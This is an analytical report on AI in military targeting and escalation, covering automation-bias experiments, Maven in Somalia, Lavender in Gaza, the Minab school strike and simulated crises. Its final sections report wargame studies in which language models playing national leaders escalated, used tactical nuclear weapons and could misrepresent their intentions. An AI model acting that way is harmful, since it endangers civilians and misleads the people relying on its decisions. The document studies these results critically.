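A screen can also display how reliable the software is. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and their average trust rose from 0.59 to 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the described precision rose from moderate to maximum. In the aircraft task, describing an AI as extensively tested made the general public only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change an answer, but cadets changed theirs nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, human or AI. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, but the advice was right or wrong at random regardless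 of the description, so the cadets were giving more weight to advice that was no better. Displayed confidence helps only if it is accurate, and these experiments did not test a score that changes from target to target.

Explanations seem more promising. In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval rates between software and human officers and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the targets are right. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that the best designs make users verify the advice independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

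Holbrook and colleagues suggest forcing people to deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants had already committed to an answer, with no time limit, and most still deferred to the advice. For a delay to help, people probably need more evidence to examine, such as a second camera angle.

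A second reviewer is an old safeguard, and its value depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each misses 20% of wrong targets and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. That figure stays close to 20% if the second person sees the same screen and tends to miss what the first one missed. A headquarters with its own radar data could have been an independent check on the Patriot battery.

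The closest experiment to one with a second reviewer is *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), in which the same adviser gave a second opinion. After three months with a robot or human adviser in a simulated command centre, 62 American cadets decided how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 30 changed their answers, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. An opposing view can evidently undo earlier advice, but the cadets may have followed whichever advice came last, and the study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice.

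### From the laboratory to combat

The percentages from these experiments would probably not hold in a real operations room. Most participants were civilians or cadets in their early twenties, and none of their decisions could kill anyone. Real consequences might make officers more careful about civilians, or more afraid of letting a dangerous target escape.

Two features of the aircraft task probably make people look more independent than they would be at work. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, so they always had a judgement to compare with it, but an officer who starts from a list of recommended targets may never form one. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and an army would not keep software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems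 than with systems of varying accuracy, so months of good recommendations could leave an officer badly prepared for the first wrong one.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the effect of orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's standard procedures can require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, so even an unbiased operator will act on its mistakes. The Patriot crews worked under such a procedure, so testing crew members individually on pictures of aircraft might not have revealed the danger.

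## What happened to human review in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces seldom publish how they chose a target or who checked it, so outsiders have to work out how people reviewed targets from partial evidence. In Somalia, outsiders can compare strikes and civilian deaths before and after the US military introduced targeting software. The evidence on Gaza is mainly the testimony of Israeli intelligence officers. The evidence on Iran centres on one strike, which hit a school in the town of Minab, and on officials' accounts of an inquiry the Pentagon has not published.

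The figures for Somalia cover 217 strikes but include nothing about how anyone reviewed those strikes. The Israeli officers described their reviews in detail, but outsiders cannot match those reviews to particular deaths. Much more is known about the attack in Minab, but one strike is not enough to estimate how often reviewers fail.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military brought Project Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) divided strike records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, into those before and after that date. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is a version of the same article, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian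 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The remaining 19 reflect greater harm per strike. That increase is less certain than the rise in strikes. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 32 of the 153 later ones (a little over one in five). With numbers that small, a gap of this size would appear by chance roughly one time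 in four even if the risk to civilians had not changed.

The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but it fits a change in American policy at least as well. US forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. In March 2017, President Trump loosened those rules by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. The rules had already begun to change under President Obama. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* cites a 2016 report that his administration had quietly allowed air strikes to protect American and African troops.

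The largest proportional increase in strikes probably came with the new rules, although Maven could have contributed to the later growth. The War Horse, also using Airwars data, reports 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts are comparable, nearly all the other 45 strikes in the "before" period took place in the first eleven months of 2017. The rate would then have risen from fewer than two strikes a month in 2016 to about four a month in 2017, before Maven arrived, and to about six a month afterwards.

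The counts are uncertain. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the collection method may have changed halfway through the "after" period. On the same page, Airwars estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. Shabibi's two periods alone add up to a minimum of 104, which suggests that the analysis includes some weaker allegations. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed by a strike in April 2018.

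Early versions of the software were also poor. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. That attitude could have harmed civilians whatever software the crews used.

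Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced civilian harm. The figures support this, and they count against the claim that Maven's early years prove AI makes strikes more precise. But they don't show that Maven increased civilian harm, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise.

Maven's role is better documented in a strike in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US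 military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software worked. It showed the commander a vehicle that people had overlooked, but it could not identify who was inside, and he had to judge that in the middle of a raid. Better detection can therefore give commanders more decisions to make without the information they need to make them well.

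### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They described Lavender, a system that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for other people in Gaza who resembled them. It gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequently changing phones or addresses.

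Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant, so the length of the list depended on their choice. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names. According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for general use about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas.

If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would be wrong. That estimate is rough, since a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of about 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. Lowering the threshold would probably add more weak matches and raise the error rate. The army also measured mistakes against its own definition of a Hamas member. One officer said the training data had included employees of Gaza's internal security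 ministry, whom the officer did not consider militants. Humanitarian law protects many people who work for an armed group's civilian institutions, so the share of names that were unlawful targets could have been higher than 10%.

Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an officer who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens of them every day". The officer felt their own role added nothing except a stamp of approval. The check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man, because Hamas's armed wing has no women. It could catch the error if a woman was using a militant's old phone, but not if his brother was, so most wrongly marked men would have passed.

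Lack of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight-hour days could review all 37,000 names in about 26 days. An officer who handles 60 targets a day at that pace spends only 20 minutes on them, and could have given each one eight minutes in an ordinary working day, if other duties allowed. The officers said the army didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a recommendation, and that superiors pressed them for more targets. They also knew about the errors. This sounds more like the procedure the Patriot crews followed than the automation bias found in laboratory studies.

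The rules on civilian deaths probably mattered more than Lavender's mistakes. The officers said that in the early weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. They also said that a system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when a target entered the family home, where strikes were easier. In ten strikes on junior suspects, a 10% error rate would mean one wrongly chosen man. The reported limits would allow 150 to 200 civilian deaths in those strikes, even if every suspect were a militant. These limits were maximums, not averages, but better software would not have changed them.

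The Israeli military denied much of this. It told the Guardian, which published the testimony at the same time, that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and check that it was lawful.

Some later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by an AI chief in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The speaker described software that starts from known members of a group and finds others like them, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with the denial, although the speaker also insisted that people made the decisions. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued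 on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had always followed the law.

The evidence for permissive rules and for software that looks for militants therefore comes from more than one source. The claims about 20-second reviews and a 10% error rate depend much more on the original six officers. The Guardian had access to their testimony but conducted no interviews of its own, so its reporting was not an independent check. Even if the officers described their own units accurately, those units may not have been typical.

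### The strike on the Minab school

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, a school day. Between 10:30 and 11:30 that morning, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first struck the lower floor. Children then went upstairs, where the second killed many of them.

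There has been no final count of the dead, and estimates vary. The UN mission counted at least 156. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis (Orenstein, 2026), reports that at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents died, and that between 170 and 264 pupils and an unknown number of adults were present. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, most of them children, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. But Egypt Independent cites the same media for 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children died.

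The missiles probably hit their intended target. The UN mission concluded that they were aimed at the school building. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound, according to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*. The remaining question is why American planners had chosen the building.

The school stood on land that had once been part of the military compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September and sourced to officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Satellite images showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack. At least some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but the information did not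 reach the main database planners used for targeting, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, similarly reports that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange information.

In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of new locations to their target lists, each with a large intelligence file that somebody had to review. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that it was unclear whether the school was one of these new locations or had been on a list since it was part of the compound.

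Officials agree that Maven helped select targets, but accounts of its role differ. Klare cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, in which it helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. These accounts could all be true if Claude sorted and ranked sites already in military databases. In that case, the software may have recommended the school because people had recorded it as a base.

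Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, insisted that people then approved the strike, according to Particle News' *Pentagon probes AI role after US strike on Iranian school*. His statement does not establish what they checked. An officer who compared the recommendation with the same out-of-date database would have found that the two agreed. That check would have made the officer more confident but provided little new evidence, as when the Patriot crew got no reply from the Tornado.

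### The inquiries and the legal arguments

The US military opened a formal investigation in March, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that early evidence indicated an American missile had hit the school. CENTCOM received the investigators' findings in April. Egypt Independent reported that, according to an official, the Pentagon needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The findings remain unpublished, so most of what the public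 knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, who may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

On 17 September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in the Minab strike and in a second strike the same day as Minab. The report is not legally binding. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. As reported by Gulf News, neither response addressed the evidence about the school.

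Legal scholars have disagreed more about how seriously the strike broke the law than about whether it did. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), argues that the failure to keep current, verified intelligence before hitting a fixed site violated Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires precautions in attacks. Orenstein also stresses that the school had been visibly civilian for a decade. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. An analysis in Lawfare adds that calling the strike a mistake does not excuse it if American forces had failed to keep their "no strike" lists up to date.

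A war crime is harder to prove, because it usually depends on what the people responsible knew or were willing to risk. Planners who honestly believed they were striking a naval building could still have breached the duty to check. To convict them of a crime, a prosecutor would probably need evidence that they had ignored warnings or had not cared what the building was. The analyst's note would matter a great deal, particularly if anyone who approved the strike had read it. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

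Critics of the Pentagon have also pointed to cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close its civilian-harm office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which an earlier administration had set up to help commanders understand where civilians were. More staff might have asked for newer pictures of Minab, so the cuts are a plausible reason why nobody caught the database error in 2026. But the error was years older than the cuts, and earlier staff had not corrected it either.

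The most concrete response reported since the strike is more automation. According to The Decoder, AI is supposed to close the gaps the inquiry found in CENTCOM's targeting. Software could do some of this well, for example by flagging every target whose file is older than the latest satellite images, or by linking analysts' notes to the database. That would address the particular failure at Minab, but it would help less when a building's use changes and its appearance doesn't, such as when families move into a barracks. Someone would also still need the authority to remove a flagged target from the list.

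### Bad data, bad software, too little time or permissive rules

Bad data is the best-supported cause of the Minab strike. If the database had listed the site as a school, planners would very probably not have struck it. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be to blame and that the mistake reflected a common human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its sources.

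But bad data is hard to separate from software whose purpose is to combine data. Maven may have displayed an entry from before 2016 alongside recent drone footage without making the difference in age obvious. Lawfare published a separate argument that AI magnifies old sources of error because it lets bad data produce bad results faster and on a larger scale. In a slower campaign, months might have passed before anyone looked at the same wrong entry.

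There is no good evidence that software malfunctioned at Minab. Critics often cite Maven's accuracy in recognising objects, but it has little bearing on the school, a fixed building that everyone could locate and whose recorded use was wrong. Air Force Times gives Maven's accuracy as about 60%, falling below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 and describe tasks like spotting a vehicle in an image. If the software did not compare new images with old ones, that would be a more relevant weakness. Tools for this exist, but Semafor reports that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison.

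In Gaza, by contrast, the reported errors came from the software's predictions. Bad training data made them worse, and the officers' reviews did little to correct them. If Lavender's scores had been perfect, fewer uninvolved men would have died, but the rules would still have allowed the deaths of targets' neighbours.

Lack of time may also have contributed to the Minab strike. Bloomberg's sources listed compressed timelines among the failures, and the growing target lists would have added to reviewers' work. But the school was in a fixed location, and planners had been working on Iranian targets for years. If checking a target against a recent satellite image took ten minutes, which is a guess, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Suitable images or analysts may have been scarce, but a check on this scale still looks feasible, which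 is the term the law uses. Any shortage of time on the day of the attack therefore seems to have resulted from earlier choices about staff and priorities.

More time with the old file alone would only have made an officer more certain that the school was a base.

In Somalia, the rules were loosened before Maven arrived. The officers' testimony and later reporting indicate that permissive rules were a large part of the reason for civilian deaths in Gaza. Only the unpublished inquiry into Minab is likely to show whether CENTCOM's procedures allowed officers to approve a fixed target without a recent check. If they did, the rules were too loose. If a check was required, somebody skipped it, and investigators would need to find out why.

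These causes can also combine. At Minab, a correct database, a tool that flagged changes, or a reviewer with a fresh image might each have prevented the deaths. So evidence that people made the original mistake does not clear the software or the commanders who set the pace.

### What defenders of these systems argue

On the available evidence, people seem to have made every final decision in all three wars, as defenders of military AI say. But those people include the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, so this is a weaker defence than it sounds. Formal approval establishes who is responsible for a strike, which matters in law, but not whether that person could have caught a mistake.

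Another defence is that faster analysis can spare civilians. Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The idea is reasonable, since software that compared old and new images of Minab could have saved the school, and quicker analysis can leave more time to notice people near a target. The Somali figures don't support this idea, but they don't refute it either, because the models of 2017 were far cruder than today's and Palantir took over much of the work only after Google left the project in 2018.

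How commanders use the technology may matter more than what it can do. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), other former officials said the software had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind it might be unable to keep up. The same tools could search for schools and hospitals on target lists, but commanders would have to ask for that and accept fewer strikes.

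### The records that would decide the question

Governments could settle most of these disputes with records that they probably hold, at least in part.

| Question | Records needed | What they would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia? | A list of the strikes that used it, with dates and the rules in force | Whether those strikes harmed civilians more often than similar strikes without it |
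| Did officers catch Lavender's mistakes? | The army's sample check, and each approval and rejection with the time taken | Whether officers rejected wrong names more often than right ones |
| Why did officers approve the Minab strike? | The target file, the dates of its images, the analyst's note and Maven's log | Whether a warning reached anyone who could have stopped the attack |
| Does faster analysis spare civilians? | Strikes on similar targets planned with and without the software | Whether civilian deaths per strike fell, and whether the number of strikes rose |

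Records of rejected targets are as important as records of strikes, because a list of strikes includes only the recommendations that people accepted and can't show how often they rejected one. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* asks investigators to examine how AI may have contributed at each step of the Minab attack and to publish the results.

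For some strikes, the military may have no record of whether AI was used. In February 2024, an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the more than 85 targets struck that night. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and the Independent asked about the software's role, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

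In 2025, the head of the agency that runs Maven's image recognition said it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If that label stays with a target until the strike, investigators will later know which attacks involved the software, but they will still need to know what the reviewer saw and for how long. Airwars has examined the US military's assessments of civilian harm, including more than 1,000 that the New York Times obtained, and found that the military had not investigated in them the technology used to choose targets.

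## Escalation when both sides automate

The mistakes in Somalia, Gaza and Minab were in one side's targeting. When both sides let software open fire, one side's mistake can set off the other's weapons, and both may fire several times before anyone in command knows. Analysts sometimes call this a "flash war", a term used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. Nobody has publicly documented a battle that started this way, so the evidence comes from a stock-market crash, wargames and computer simulations.

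### Fifty seconds at a disputed reef

Suppose two navies, A and B, patrol a disputed reef with uncrewed boats. Neither government wants a battle, but each lets its boats return fire without human approval because it fears losing them before an operator can react.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | B's boat swerves to avoid a fishing net and is now heading for A's boat, 400 metres away, at 20 metres a second |
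| 1 second | A's software classifies the swerve as the start of an attack by an explosive boat |
| 3 seconds | A's boat opens fire and disables B's |
| 6 seconds | B's missile battery on the coast, nine kilometres away, automatically launches a missile at A's boat |
| 10 seconds | A's uncrewed missile ship, 20 kilometres from the battery, traces the launch and fires at the battery |
| 20 seconds | The first alerts reach duty officers on both sides |
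| 36 seconds | B's missile sinks A's boat |
| 50 seconds | A's missile hits the battery and kills some of its crew |
| 3 minutes | The duty officers reach their commanders by telephone |

The crew of B's battery learn of the clash first, when they hear their own launcher fire and don't know why. By the time the duty officers get their alerts, both missiles are in the air. Afterwards, A's records will contain an attack run by B, and B's will contain unprovoked gunfire by A, so each government will have evidence that the other started it.

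The times are invented, but they show where the danger lies. A's boat had at most 20 seconds before a collision, so there was some reason to let it act alone. Nothing threatened B's battery, and if B had required a person to approve the launch, the clash could have ended with one damaged boat and no deaths. Automatic retaliation is therefore much more dangerous than automatic defence against incoming missiles, although both let weapons fire without human approval.

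### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Something similar happened on American financial markets on 6 May 2010, when shares lost almost $1 trillion in value within minutes and then recovered most of it. That afternoon, one trader's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

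Each program followed its instructions, and the damage came from the way they interacted. The same is true of the boats at the reef.

But at 2:45 p.m. the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The pause stopped everyone trading those contracts because they all used that exchange. Rival armies have no shared operator that can halt both sides' weapons. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the day's most distorted trades, whereas a missile strike can't be undone.

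The comparison also exaggerates the speed of a battle. Trading programs can complete thousands of trades in a few seconds, but missiles need time to fly and launchers run out of ammunition. The two armies could use that time to recall their weapons, if the weapons accepted a recall order and somebody was ready to send one.

### Accidents between systems that nobody tested together

The crash is a model for accidental escalation, but automation could also cause escalation by pressuring leaders to strike first or by removing the pauses in which they signal restraint. Better software might prevent many accidents without solving the other two problems.

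An army can test its own software against decoys and bad weather, but not against a rival's secret software. Even a low error rate may be too high. If opposing patrols meet 50 times a day and software misreads one meeting in 10,000, a false alarm will occur about every 200 days. Whether it becomes a battle depends on what the other side has automated. No system was set to return fire automatically when the Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

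Rules for encounters at sea can reduce false alarms, but existing ones fit uncrewed vessels badly. Breaking Defense reports that some call for precautions such as round-the-clock lookouts, which a vessel without a crew can't provide, and that others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

### The fear of losing quickly

Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) is the best-known argument about the pressure to strike first. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz examines the potential of autonomous weapons to speed up operations and to reduce human control over battlefield choices. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his central point about speed, that a side fighting at machine speed can win a conflict faster but can also lose it faster. A government that might lose within hours has less reason to wait to see what its opponent intends.

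Suppose a government expects losses of 100 if the enemy strikes first and 40 if it strikes first itself. If p is the probability that the enemy is about to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100p, so striking first looks better once p is above 0.4. If faster weapons reduce the expected loss from striking first to 10, the threshold falls to 0.1, so a much weaker suspicion is enough. The enemy can make the same calculation, and knowing this gives each side more reason to expect an attack.

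Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if that fear were unfounded.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) applies the argument to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear that a fast conventional war will leave them no time to decide may adopt "launch on warning" (firing before enemy missiles land) or "pre-delegation" (giving lower-ranking commanders authority to launch). Either policy makes a false alarm more likely to start a nuclear war.

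Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want systems that work, so both have reason not to automate the most dangerous decisions. In Horowitz's view, much depends on how sure a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the calculation above, certain retaliation would make striking first nearly as bad as being struck, which pushes the threshold close to 1. The danger is therefore greatest for states whose nuclear forces are small or easy to find. AI could put more states in that position if it helped their enemies track submarines and mobile launchers.

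### Lost time for signals

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings. Both governments had days to send messages, hold forces back and see how the other responded. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A procedure that launched weapons automatically in response to the warning would have left no time for that judgement.

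Automation can remove such pauses even if no software malfunctions and nobody wants to strike first. Ships that halt 50 kilometres from an enemy's coast may be signalling restraint, but software that measures only distance and speed will still record a fleet nearby. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those of de-escalation.

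Governments could restore pauses, for instance by limiting how many times a weapon may fire before a person must renew its permission. A limit of one reply from each side would not have saved the crew of B's battery, but it would have stopped the fighting there until somebody decided to continue.

### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, based its report partly on a wargame in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had large numbers of automated forces. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published a step-by-step account of the game in December 2020.

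The game began when China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system advising Chinese forces. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese warships then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

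China's AI next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

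RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the published sequence of events is better evidence of misunderstanding. The allies could not interpret an order that came from China's AI, and China may have seen attacks on uncrewed targets as low-risk. No step in the account resembles the rapid exchange at the reef. This was also only one game, and different players might have chosen differently.

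### When uncrewed losses restrain retaliation

Uncrewed forces can also make escalation less likely, because a government that has lost a drone has no dead crew to avenge. RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces on the battlefield are uncrewed, as was largely true of the American and Japanese side. It judged escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are at risk on the battlefield, which was closer to China's position.

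An incident in June 2019 supports part of this. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump called off a planned strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He may have had other reasons, but that argument would have been much harder to make if a crew had died.

The same restraint can make attacks on drones more tempting. In the RAND game, China attacked an uncrewed ship and then uncrewed aircraft, and the allies eventually replied by killing a submarine crew. RAND also found that crewed forces may be better at deterring attacks, since an enemy knows that killing people will probably bring a response.

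Whether replacing crewed aircraft with drones reduces retaliation depends on how much more often the enemy attacks drones. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to retaliation one time in four, and the loss of a drone one time in 20. Using drones would then reduce the number of retaliatory strikes unless the enemy attacked more than five times as often. Nobody has good estimates of either retaliation rate. The lower rate for drones also depends on a person deciding how to respond. At the reef, B's automated battery launched its missile just as it would have if the disabled boat had carried a crew.

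### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also put language models, the software behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three scenarios. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model led eight imaginary nations for 14 turns and chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack.

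None of the models significantly reduced tensions over a simulation. When the simulation started without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none. For a version of GPT-4 without safety training, about 7% of actions were nuclear attacks.

The escalation score is hard to interpret because it adds up very different kinds of actions. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although only Llama-2-Chat used violence. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, many of them mild. All five models are now well out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called the study an illustrative proof of concept.

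Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in 21 games between two nuclear-armed states. Both sides chose their actions at the same time, from about 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, which they were free to misrepresent. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those for battlefield targets, in 95% of the games. The models differed a good deal:

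| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may behave very differently in another. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

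The simulation included accidents that could replace a nuclear action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one, it had ordered what it called a "controlled" set of strikes on military targets. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, opponents reduced their level of force only 25% of the time. The game's rules probably contributed to both results. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a side with enough territory won. A model that held back while its opponent escalated would therefore tend to lose. This fairly represents some crises, but real leaders also have to consider how many of their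 own people would die.

### Why a later test found so little nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models on a much larger scale, collecting about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. Half of its 151 scenarios were about escalation. In those, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%.

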